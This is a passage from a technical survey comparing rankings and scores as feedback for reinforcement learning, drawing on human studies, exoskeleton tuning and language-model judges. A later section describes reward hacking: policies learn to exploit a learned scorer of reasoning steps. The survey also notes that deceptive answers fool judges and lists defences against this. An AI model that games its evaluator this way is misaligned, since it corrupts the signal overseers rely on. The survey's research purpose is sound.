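The strongest theoretical case for fitting rewards is the preference-to-reward reduction of Wang and colleagues. Their procedure, described earlier, needs no more episodes than learning from numeric rewards, and it asks the judge only when the plausible reward functions disagree. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of judgements is at most of order

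d² / (α² · g²)

where d measures how complicated the set of possible reward functions is, α is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the error in each reward that the learning algorithm can tolerate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features, so twice as many features take about four times as many judgements. For a task with a modest number of states and actions, g is about the acceptable shortfall divided by the number of steps. Halving the acceptable shortfall therefore also takes four times as many judgements.

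Wang and colleagues compare this method with two simpler ways to use a judge. If the judge evaluates every episode, its workload grows with the length of training, and the learner has to wait for each answer. Fitting the complete reward function before training requires comparisons that cover everything the policy might do. Unless a good dataset already exists, collecting these comparisons is at least as hard as the reinforcement learning problem.

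Besides the known link function and the tolerance for small errors mentioned earlier, the guarantee requires that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers. The reduction recovers the size of the reward for each complete episode but doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, so the algorithm must be able to learn from one reward per episode. To supply a reward at every step, the judge would have to compare single actions in particular states.

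Pavlovic and colleagues do recover rewards for single steps, and they do not assume that the learner already knows the environment. Their algorithm, PROSTO, receives one comparison per round:

1. Fit a reward for each state and action to all earlier comparisons, using the logistic link and a penalty on complicated functions.
2. Estimate from the recorded episodes how the environment responds to each action.
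3. Add random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the comparisons say little. Do this twice, and work out a policy for each version.
4. Run both policies from the same starting state and ask the judge which episode was better.

The noise makes the policies try unfamiliar behaviour. If the rewards and the environment vary smoothly with the state and action, in a sense defined by a function called a kernel, Pavlovic and colleagues prove that the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, but the guaranteed rate can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many rounds if the kernel's smoothness parameter equals the number of dimensions of the state and action, and 4,096 times as many if it is half that number. For very smooth functions, the factor approaches four.

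These are upper limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice. For the same family of kernels, researchers only recently proved a similar result for numeric rewards, and nobody has shown that the method behind it can run in a reasonable time. It is still unknown whether PROSTO's rate is the best possible, so the theory does not show how much comparisons slow learning in this setting.

### When to use which

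A reward model is better when judgements are scarce and the task allows the learner to reuse them. TROFI learned from as few as ten ranked episodes, though it already had recordings of reasonable behaviour. Yu's direct method used about a million comparisons on Half Cheetah even after a tenfold reduction. People can't supply that many, so the direct approach is limited to short tasks or very coarse feedback when the judges are human. A reward model is also useful when developers must retrain policies often or can't run new episodes.

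Yu recommends checking first whether a reward per step explains the comparisons. One can do this with little extra work by fitting the model to some of the comparisons and measuring how many of the others it predicts correctly. If it gets many wrong, direct comparison is likely to work better. High accuracy is encouraging but not conclusive, as the Half Cheetah result shows.

Direct ranking works well when a judge is inexpensive and available throughout training, especially if the policy will end up behaving very differently from the episodes in any early dataset. It is also the natural choice when preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. DPO is most suitable for text, with a fixed set of comparisons and a deterministic environment.

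A designer can also combine the two routes, as GOPO does by ranking the scores of a reward model.

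## When people rank more easily than they score

Researchers who learn from human judgements often ask for comparisons instead of scores because they say people compare more reliably. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence for this from web search and autonomous driving. The claim combines three ideas. People have no stable numeric scale, so the same episode might get a 6 today and a 7 tomorrow. Different people also use a scale differently, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) mentions raters who tend to give inflated or conservative scores. Choosing the better of two episodes also takes less effort than scoring each one.

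In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue that scores can be assumed to contain at least as much information as comparisons only if people compare two things by privately scoring each one. In that case, anyone with both scores could work out the comparison, but nobody could work out the scores from the comparison. They tested whether people compare things this way.

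### Seven tasks, compared and scored

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to either score items or compare them. Those scoring entered a number for each item, such as a person's age or the distance between two cities. Those comparing saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value.

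The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items scored higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Rating advertising taglines and rating search results have no right answer, so the "error" for those two tasks is how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
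|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring on every task, although the difference on taglines was only two points. On distances, the scores put pairs in the right order barely more often than chance. Differences between people's scales can't explain this, because each converted comparison uses two numbers from the same worker. People seem to know which of two distances is longer without being able to estimate either one reliably.

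The times make comparing look somewhat faster than it was. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which re-analyses these data, lists 500 comparisons from the 100 workers on the tagline task, or five per worker, although there were ten taglines. A worker who compared therefore gave half as many answers as one who scored. Per answer, a tagline comparison took 50 seconds and a score took 34. On the piano notes both took about 13 seconds, and on distances a comparison was still faster, at about 11 seconds against 19.

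A comparison also gives less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues checked which kind of answer gives better estimates once several people's answers are combined. They drew five workers from each version at random, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For the comparisons they used the Thurstone model, which estimates the size of differences from how often people disagree. They rescaled all estimates and true values to run from −1 to 1. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the estimated order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

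| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons always ordered the items more accurately than scoring did, but they estimated sizes clearly better only for distances, where scoring had been much noisier. Scoring's tiny lead on spelling mistakes is well within the variation between draws, and comparisons came that close with half as many answers.

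Shah and colleagues also prove that which method is better depends only on the noise levels, not on the number of judgements. With d items and n judgements, the average squared error of scoring is d·σ²/n, where σ is the noise in one score, and the error of comparing shrinks at the same rate. The theorem's bounds are too wide to show exactly how noisy scores must be before comparing is better. They guarantee an advantage for comparing only if a score is at least nine times as noisy as a comparison. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

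### Rating clips of a robot

These items are quick to look at, but an episode has to be watched. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of feedback for teaching simulated robots. Twenty non-experts each spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order with a break in between. Seven taught a cheetah-like robot to run, seven taught a swimmer, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and participants could rate each one only "good" or "bad".

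The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, or one every 4.3 seconds, but only 8.7 comparisons, or one every 6.9 seconds. Each comparison covers two clips, so people spent about 3.4 seconds per clip when comparing, less than when rating. In the tagline task, comparing was also quicker per item and slower per answer.

Each rating or comparison carries at most one bit, so half an hour produced up to 420 bits from ratings and 260 from comparisons. Policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. In the questionnaires, people found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

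This result does not contradict that of Shah and colleagues, because a coarse scale avoids most of the trouble that people have with numbers. Judging something "good" or "bad" is much easier than estimating a number of miles. When one of the researchers rated clips of the cheetah on scales with two to eight classes, the policy learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people can't attach a clear meaning to each of many classes, so their ratings become inconsistent. This test had only one rater and three runs per scale.

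In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants chose different numbers of classes, which is direct evidence that people use scales differently. Some put only a single episode in a class. Participants gave the rating task a low mental workload score, 2.05 out of 7 on a standard questionnaire, but nobody in the study made comparisons, so it doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues also expect people's scales to shift during training, with people distinguishing several kinds of bad episode while the agent is still bad and lumping them together later. R4 can therefore merge its lowest classes as better episodes appear.

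Evidence from people is scarce in this field. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on anyone but their authors.

### What it costs to rank eight episodes

Kharyal and colleagues point out that a judge must assess twice as many episodes to make 100 comparisons as to give 100 ratings. The difference can be larger when the judge ranks a whole group. The table shows how much viewing eight episodes require if the judge must rewatch both episodes for every comparison.

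| Method | Judgements | Episodes watched | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each as good or bad | 8 | 8 | 8 bits |
| Score each on a five-point scale | 8 | 8 | 18.6 bits |
| Sort by merging | 17 or fewer | 34 or fewer | 15.3 bits |
| Compare all pairs | 28 | 56 | 15.3 bits if the answers are consistent |

Merge sort ranks eight episodes in at most 17 comparisons. It uses four to put the episodes into ordered pairs, at most six to merge the pairs into two ordered groups of four, and at most seven to merge those groups. The 15.3 bits come from the 40,320 possible orders of eight episodes. If all orders are equally likely, it takes 15.3 yes-or-no answers on average to single one out, so no method that compares two episodes at a time can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 16 comparisons.

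At the speeds that White and colleagues measured, rating eight episodes would take 34 seconds, ranking them with a merge sort would take up to two minutes, and comparing every pair would take more than three minutes. If each episode lasted ten minutes, rating all eight would take 80 minutes and a merge sort would take up to 5 hours and 40 minutes.

Judging all pairs takes the most comparisons but is least affected by mistakes. A judge who gets one comparison in ten wrong will get all 17 comparisons of a merge sort right only 17% of the time, and a single mistake in the last merge can move an episode several places. With all pairs, each episode's position depends on seven answers, so one mistake moves it by at most one place.

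A judge with a perfect memory could watch each episode once and then rank all eight. This is realistic for images on one screen, but not for long episodes. In the exoskeleton experiments described next, people had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once. A compromise is to compare each episode only with the one before it, which gives seven comparisons from eight viewings. These comparisons give a full ranking only if each episode is judged better than the one before it, or each is judged worse.

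Watching an episode takes most of the time, so it can help to ask more than one question about it. For example, Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much a better answer was worth, which added little time.

### Exoskeletons that wearers tune by comparing

Comparisons are especially useful when a person can feel the quality of an episode but no instrument measures it. Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, walks for people who have lost the use of their legs. Its walking pattern, or gait, depends on settings such as step length, and the best setting is the one the wearer finds most comfortable. Researchers tuning other exoskeletons minimise the energy the wearer burns, but Atalante's wearers don't need to make any effort to walk, so their energy use doesn't indicate how comfortable they are. Here, each setting is a policy and each short walk is an episode.

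Tucker and colleagues tuned the step length for three able-bodied people, choosing among 15 lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres. Each trial went as follows:

1. The learner picks a step length that may be the best one, given the answers so far.
2. The wearer walks with it for as long as they need to form an opinion.
3. They say whether it was better or worse than the previous walk, or that they have no preference.
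4. They may also ask for longer or shorter steps, which the learner treats as a comparison that the suggested length has won.

Each person did 20 trials. A complete ranking of 15 lengths needs at least 41 comparisons, but the learner assumes that similar lengths feel similar, so it also uses each answer to estimate the comfort of neighbouring lengths. As a check, the wearers tried the lengths with the highest, average and lowest estimated comfort in random order and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three gave the predicted order, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. The test was easy because it didn't compare the best length with others of nearly equal estimated comfort.

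In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), six people tuned six settings of an exoskeleton's gait at once, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten values per setting would give a million gaits, too many for the learner to keep an estimate for each. In each trial it considers only the gaits along a random line through the best gait so far, plus those the wearer has already tried. Most of the wearers' choices fitted a measure of balance in motion, but one person's fitted a measure of balance at rest. A single best gait for everyone would therefore have suited that person badly.

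Later studies have reduced the effort further. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons per person at each walking speed. A session took about 20 minutes, with regular breaks so that tiredness would not affect participants' choices. The five participants then preferred the tuned settings to random ones 90.7% of the time. Random settings are a weak baseline, but a smaller group also used about 15% less energy than when walking unassisted. The method in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) adjusts the device in real time as the wearer answers.

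In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) measure how much data their method needs by counting settings tried rather than questions asked. Each time a person tries a setting, they rate it as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, and compare it with another setting. The learner gives the comparison twice the weight of the rating. It also shares answers between similar conditions, such as nearby walking speeds. The study used data from nine healthy adults. With five settings tried per condition, the learner's estimates of their preferences correlated with estimates from all the data at 0.72 for an ankle device and 0.53 for an elbow device. Without sharing, a learner would have needed about eight settings per condition to do as well for the ankle and six for the elbow. The analysis used recorded answers, so the benefit during live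 tuning is still unproven.

These experiments succeed with a few dozen judgements because they tune between one and six parameters, whereas a neural network has thousands or more. They also rely on the claim that people compare better than they score, but do not test it.

### Images ranked by hand

Tang and colleagues used ZO-RankSGD to improve images from Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise and a text prompt into a picture. With a suitable sampling method, the same noise always gives the same picture, and slightly different noise gives a similar one. The researchers changed only the noise, which consists of 576 numbers. Many users of the model do something similar when they generate several pictures and keep the best.

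Each round showed six pictures. In some rounds, the judge ranked as many of the best as they wished, and the algorithm used the ranking to work out a direction in which to change the noise. In others, the judge picked only the best of several pictures along that direction. After 10 to 20 rounds, the hands and eyes in one picture looked more realistic, and another included the orange juice mentioned in its prompt. Tang and colleagues also had CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, rank pictures for 50 rounds. Some of the resulting pictures were worse than the originals.

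This is a demonstration, not a controlled test. The researchers ranked the pictures themselves, and the evidence consists of examples. It also isn't clear how much the rankings contributed. By the earlier estimate of 1.6 independent comparisons per parameter, one accurate step for 576 parameters takes about 900 comparisons. A ranking of six pictures is worth about six, so 20 rankings would supply about a seventh of what one step needs. The algorithm also keeps the best picture seen so far, so some of the improvement probably came from choosing among 60 to 120 pictures.

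### When the episodes look alike

Small changes to a policy, as in ZO-RankSGD, produce episodes that look almost the same, so people often pick the wrong one. The table shows this effect under the Bradley-Terry model. The last column gives roughly how many comparisons it takes for the majority to favour the better policy 95% of the time.

| Gap in return | Chance that the judge prefers the better episode | Comparisons needed |
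|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 40 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1,100 |

Halving a small change to the policy roughly halves the gap in performance and quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Mistakes on near-ties matter when the policies in a group are slight variations of one another, because nearly every pair is then close.

People also take longer to compare such pairs. With the cheetah robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were so similar. But two similar clips would usually get the same rating, so the learner wouldn't find out which was better. White and colleagues suggest using ratings early on, when episodes differ widely, and comparisons later for finer distinctions.

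A designer can also make the differences large enough to notice. Tucker and colleagues spaced their 15 step lengths according to what wearers could tell apart, and Tang and colleagues likewise chose the size of their changes to the noise. When two settings still feel the same, it helps to let people say so, since a forced choice would only add a random answer. Liu and colleagues count "no preference" in their hip study as one vote for each setting. This leaves the estimated values unchanged but makes the learner more certain that the two settings are about equally good, so the learner usually moves on to a different pair.

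## When language models rank more reliably than they score

A language model can give far more judgements than a person, which matters because direct methods can need a million comparisons, more than people can supply. ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO already use language models as judges. A designer who does the same has to decide whether to ask the model for scores or rankings.

### Three ways to ask

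The judge's prompt contains the goal, a text description of one or more episodes and a request for a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) calls the three usual formats pointwise, pairwise and listwise. Yu's prompts for a lunar lander use all three. In the pointwise format, the judge scores one episode from 0 (very bad) to 10 (ideal). In the pairwise format, it compares two episodes and answers A, B or SAME. In the listwise format, it ranks a whole group from best to worst, with equally good episodes in the same tier.

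Scoring a group of eight episodes takes eight calls to the judge, comparing all pairs takes 28, and ranking the whole group takes one. A sorting method would need fewer than 28 pairwise comparisons, but language models' choices are not always consistent enough for it. Ranking yields all 28 comparisons, and the judge reads each description only once. However, all eight descriptions must fit into one prompt, which is difficult for long agent runs.

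### One test of all three formats

Yu compared the formats without training anything. The test used lunar-lander episodes from five stages of training. For each of 279 moments, every episode in a group that was still running had a text description of what happened from then to its end, which gave 2,046 descriptions and 6,792 pairs. The descriptions included positions, speeds, engine use and the outcome, but no rewards. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, served as judges, and the whole test cost less than $12.

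Yu used the simulator's discounted return from that moment on as the ground truth. A verdict counted as correct if it put the episode with the higher return first, and a tie counted as half correct, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Scoring | Ranking the group | Comparing two | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

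On the 823 pairs used to test comparing, it beat scoring by 8.2 points with the weaker judge and 9.9 with the stronger one. Ranking beat scoring by 7.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. All four differences are well outside the margin of error.

Yu had predicted that a stronger judge would narrow the gap, but Flash ranked slightly better than Flash-Lite and scored slightly worse. Flash gave almost half of the descriptions a score at one end of the scale, with 274 receiving a 0 and 731 a 9. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. They also changed less than Flash-Lite's when Yu listed the same episodes in a different order, with a consistency of 0.87 against 0.74.

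Ties explain most of the gap, but not all. If half of Flash's pairs tie and each tie counts as half correct, an overall accuracy of 55.3% means Flash was right on about 61% of the pairs whose two members it scored differently. Its rankings were right on 66% of all pairs, including the difficult ones.

An accuracy of 66% is still low. Every format did little better than guessing when two episodes were nearly equal, but comparing and ranking were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the difference was clear. Treating the simulator's result as the truth also lowers the figures. Both judges were almost always right when one lander had crashed and the other had not, but they agreed with the simulator only 62–66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, and the simulator withheld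 the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The goal in the prompt did not mention this condition, so the judges' answers were reasonable.

### Scores that bunch together

Other judges and tasks show the same bunching. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) has GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9% tied, and its agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting ties as half correct. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it chose a winner in almost all of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could tell apart answers that it had scored the same.

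A finer scale reduces ties but still leaves many, because judges use only some of its values. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges marked 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used at most 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five. Accounting for how often each value occurred, this scale had 7 to 12 effective levels, and a scale from 1 to 5 had three or four. At least two answers to a prompt shared the top mark in 40–47% of cases on the 0 to 100 scale, and in 77–78% when the judge could only accept or reject.

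The spread of scores also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models grade attempts at research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over the scale, while two Qwen models put most of theirs near 10.

Tied scores matter in training because GRPO weights each attempt by how far its reward is from the group's average. If a judge gives all eight attempts a 9, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the common case in which the reward combines a judge's score with an automatic check of the answer. Any part of the reward that is the same for every attempt at a problem cancels out, so a judge that gives nearly every attempt the same score adds almost no signal. If the judge supplies the whole reward and its scores differ only slightly,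 GRPO instead inflates trivial differences, as Pref-GRPO found with images.

Tied scores also don't help pick the best attempt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored a model's attempts to transcribe tables. Depending on the dataset, it gave the same score to between 24% and 42% of the pairs that clearly differed in accuracy. When the judge picked the best of eight attempts at each of 40 tables, its picks were no better than random.

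### Ranking answers that are already correct

A ranking is especially useful when an automatic check can't distinguish between attempts. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, but every attempt with the right answer then gets the same reward, however bad its reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, give the example of a model that derives X = −11 and then states the answer as 10. If the known answer is 10, the attempt earns full reward.

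Their method works on groups of eight attempts at a question about an image:

1. A program checks each final answer. Wrong attempts get a reward of 0 and correct ones get 1.
2. A language model reads all the correct attempts in one prompt and sorts them into tiers by the quality of their reasoning.
3. Each correct attempt gets one point for every correct attempt in a lower tier and half a point for every other one in its own tier. The program divides this by the number of other correct attempts and subtracts the average.
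4. The program adds the result to the reward, and GRPO trains the policy as usual.

Suppose five attempts are correct and the judge puts A first, B and C together in second place, then D, then E.

| Attempt | Points | Divided by 4 | Minus the average (0.5) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| B, C | 2.5 each | 0.625 | +0.125 | 1.125 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
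| E | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong attempts | – | – | – | 0 |

The fourth column is half the centred rank. The judge can redistribute reward among attempts that pass the check, but even the worst of these still gets more than any attempt that fails.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their main measure counts an answer only if it is correct and another language model finds that the reasoning supports it.

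| Reward | Correct | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer check only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer check, plus a separately trained scorer of single steps | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Answer check, plus the judge's score for each attempt | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer check, plus the judge's ranking of correct attempts | 55.9% | 54.7% |

With the answer check alone, the model got more answers right, but all of the gain came from answers that its reasoning did not support. Adding a judge that scored each attempt separately recovered 4.9 points, and having the same judge rank the attempts added another 2.4, so most of the benefit came from judging the reasoning at all. Ranking beat separate scoring by seven points on one benchmark and was slightly behind on another. It also needed one judge call per group instead of one per attempt.

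### A policy trained only on a model's rankings

In that method, the answer check protects the policy from the judge's worst mistakes. Yu also trained policies without such protection, in the lunar-lander variant where the craft must end up on the left half of the pad. The simulator's reward does not include this requirement. The true objective, which the policy never received, subtracts 80 points from an episode that ends on the right without a crash.

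Every 20 steps, Flash-Lite ranked the descriptions of the episodes still running, and the 20 actions that followed shared the resulting weight. Each run lasted a million steps and cost about $5. The table gives averages over five runs with the model judge and ten with the other signals.

| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, if no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's reward (PPO) | 81% | 5% | 52% |
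| True objective (PPO) | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Perfect comparisons, every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Model judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Model judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The first descriptions left out speed and leg contact. With fuller descriptions, the policy met the requirement in all five runs, even more strictly than with perfect comparisons. This is probably because the true objective gives a fixed penalty for the wrong side, which a good landing can outweigh, while the judge treated the correct side as a requirement. The landing rate varied widely between runs (27% ± 32).

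Yu attributes the shortfall to crashes with nearly equal returns, which dominate early training. Fuller descriptions raised the judge's accuracy from 74% to 78% on pairs of crashes that differed clearly, but left it at 53% on pairs with almost the same return.

Another part of the shortfall may come from the 43% of episodes in which the lander neither crashed nor came to rest before time ran out. If some of these landers were standing on the pad with their engines running, as in the earlier test, nothing would have led the judge to rank them below a landing.

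Yu had decided in advance to add more runs only if at least 70% of the episodes without a crash ended on the left and at least 80% of all episodes ended in a landing. The policies missed the second target, so the experiment stopped at five runs.

### Biases that comparing can make worse

A judge that sees several episodes at once can be influenced by their order. Gondara and colleagues separated this position bias from real preference by showing 500 candidate answers next to a fixed answer, in both orders. The verdicts ran from −2 to +2 in favour of whichever answer came first. If the judge's real preference for the candidate is q and its bias towards the first position is b, then

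verdict with the candidate first = q + b

verdict with the candidate second = −q + b

The bias b is half the sum of the two verdicts, and the preference q is half their difference. Verdicts of +1.4 and +0.4, for example, give a bias of 0.9 and a preference of 0.5. Of the three judges, Nemotron had an average bias of 0.89 towards the first answer, while DeepSeek and Qwen had an average bias of 0.33 towards the second. When the two answers were identical, Qwen called it a tie 99.6% of the time and Nemotron 42.3%. A correction worked out for one judge could therefore make another worse.

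The same bias spoiled their test of tournaments, in which the judge compared all the answers to a prompt in pairs. The program showed each pair in list order. When there were four answers, Nemotron's tournament chose the first one in the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's chose the last one 44.6% of the time, although the order had nothing to do with quality. Scores from 0 to 100 identified the best answer more often than the tournament did, 61% of the time against 54% with DeepSeek. This is stronger evidence against showing each pair in only one order than against comparing answers at all. GPT-4's scores also determined which answer counted as best, which may have favoured the scoring formats. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the bias but doubles the number of calls.

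A tight token budget can also reverse ranking's advantage over scoring. When Landesberg repeated the comparison with four answers per prompt and a strict limit on judging tokens, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

Changing the order of the answers does not remove a judge's preference for certain styles. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that language models tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and do so more when they compare two answers than when they score each alone. When two answers are side by side, a difference in length may be easier to notice than a factual error. In that paper, having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge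 Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites evidence that answers written to deceive the judge fool it more easily when it scores each answer alone.

These biases do the most damage when the episodes are equally good and the judge has to order them anyway. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library for training agents. In one of its modes, the judge must rank episodes without ties, so eight equally good episodes get centred ranks from −1 to 1, as if the differences were real. Breaking the ties at random only adds noise, but if the judge favours longer answers, the policy learns to write longer answers. Yu and Jia and colleagues avoid this by allowing tiers, which give tied episodes equal weights. Yu had also expected ties to help policies escape local optima, where no small change brings an improvement,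 but found no such effect in 15 runs.

### Policies that learn to please the judge

A policy trained against one judge for long enough can learn to produce answers that the judge rates highly for the wrong reasons. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for networks that score each step of a mathematical argument. Policies quickly learned to exploit a scorer trained on human labels, and they exploited a second scorer less often and less severely.

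The second scorer learned from a language model that assessed several attempts together, because earlier work had found joint judgements more reliable than separate ones. But joint judging made the language model's probabilities misleadingly high when every attempt had the same label, whether or not the label was right, so the researchers had to correct them.

One of AgentTune's defences is to have the judge compare attempts with each other in a single prompt. Another is to pick the judge's prompt at random from several versions, so that the policy can't adapt to one wording. The library can also cap the score of any answer that shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, however highly the judge rates it. Lyngkhoi and colleagues still recommend using the judge mainly for final evaluation, because calling it for every attempt slows training a lot for a small gain.

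Rankings make this kind of exploitation harder to notice, because centred ranks, like tournament rewards, do not show whether a policy is improving.

### Better judgements do not always train better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most accurate judgment format produces the best policy for medical and scientific questions. They compared only ways of scoring, so their results do not show whether rankings train better policies than scores.

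A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, marking each criterion either true or false or from 0 to 10. GRPO then trained two small language models on the totals. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the 0–10 scale led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. But the same judge was less accurate on that scale in all four settings where the researchers compared its verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models. The finer scale produced fewer ties, and the researchers think this made up for the lost accuracy. The differences between policies were small, usually one or two points out of 100.

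Gondara and colleagues did include comparisons. They used DeepSeek's judgements in each format to choose training examples, then fine-tuned 66 copies of a small model on them, without reinforcement learning. The models trained on chosen examples beat those trained on random ones, but no format was reliably better than another, even though the formats picked very different examples. Their choices overlapped by only 2% when they kept the top tenth. The experiment could have missed differences of a few percentage points in win rate, so it does not prove that the formats are equally good.

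### When the judge lacks the expertise

Asking a judge to rank instead of score can bring out what it already knows but can't add to that knowledge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research proposals, which no program can check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four raters, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

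The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues compared these choices with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and the two agreed on 77% of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark on 60%, and nearly all the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

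Fable 5 did only slightly better when it compared two proposals than when it scored each separately, getting 60% of the pairs right instead of 58%. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

The models did worst on pairs of proposals written in response to the same question, which are the pairs most like a group in training. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged on this basis anyway. Their accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points when the question was removed from the prompt. Eighteen pairs are too few to give a reliable figure, but the result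 suggests that a judge can be reasonably good at comparing attempts at different tasks and still be poor at picking the best of several attempts at the same task.

A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance to judge well, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 did improve with more effort, from 48% of the pairs right at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. No other model improved with more effort in both formats.
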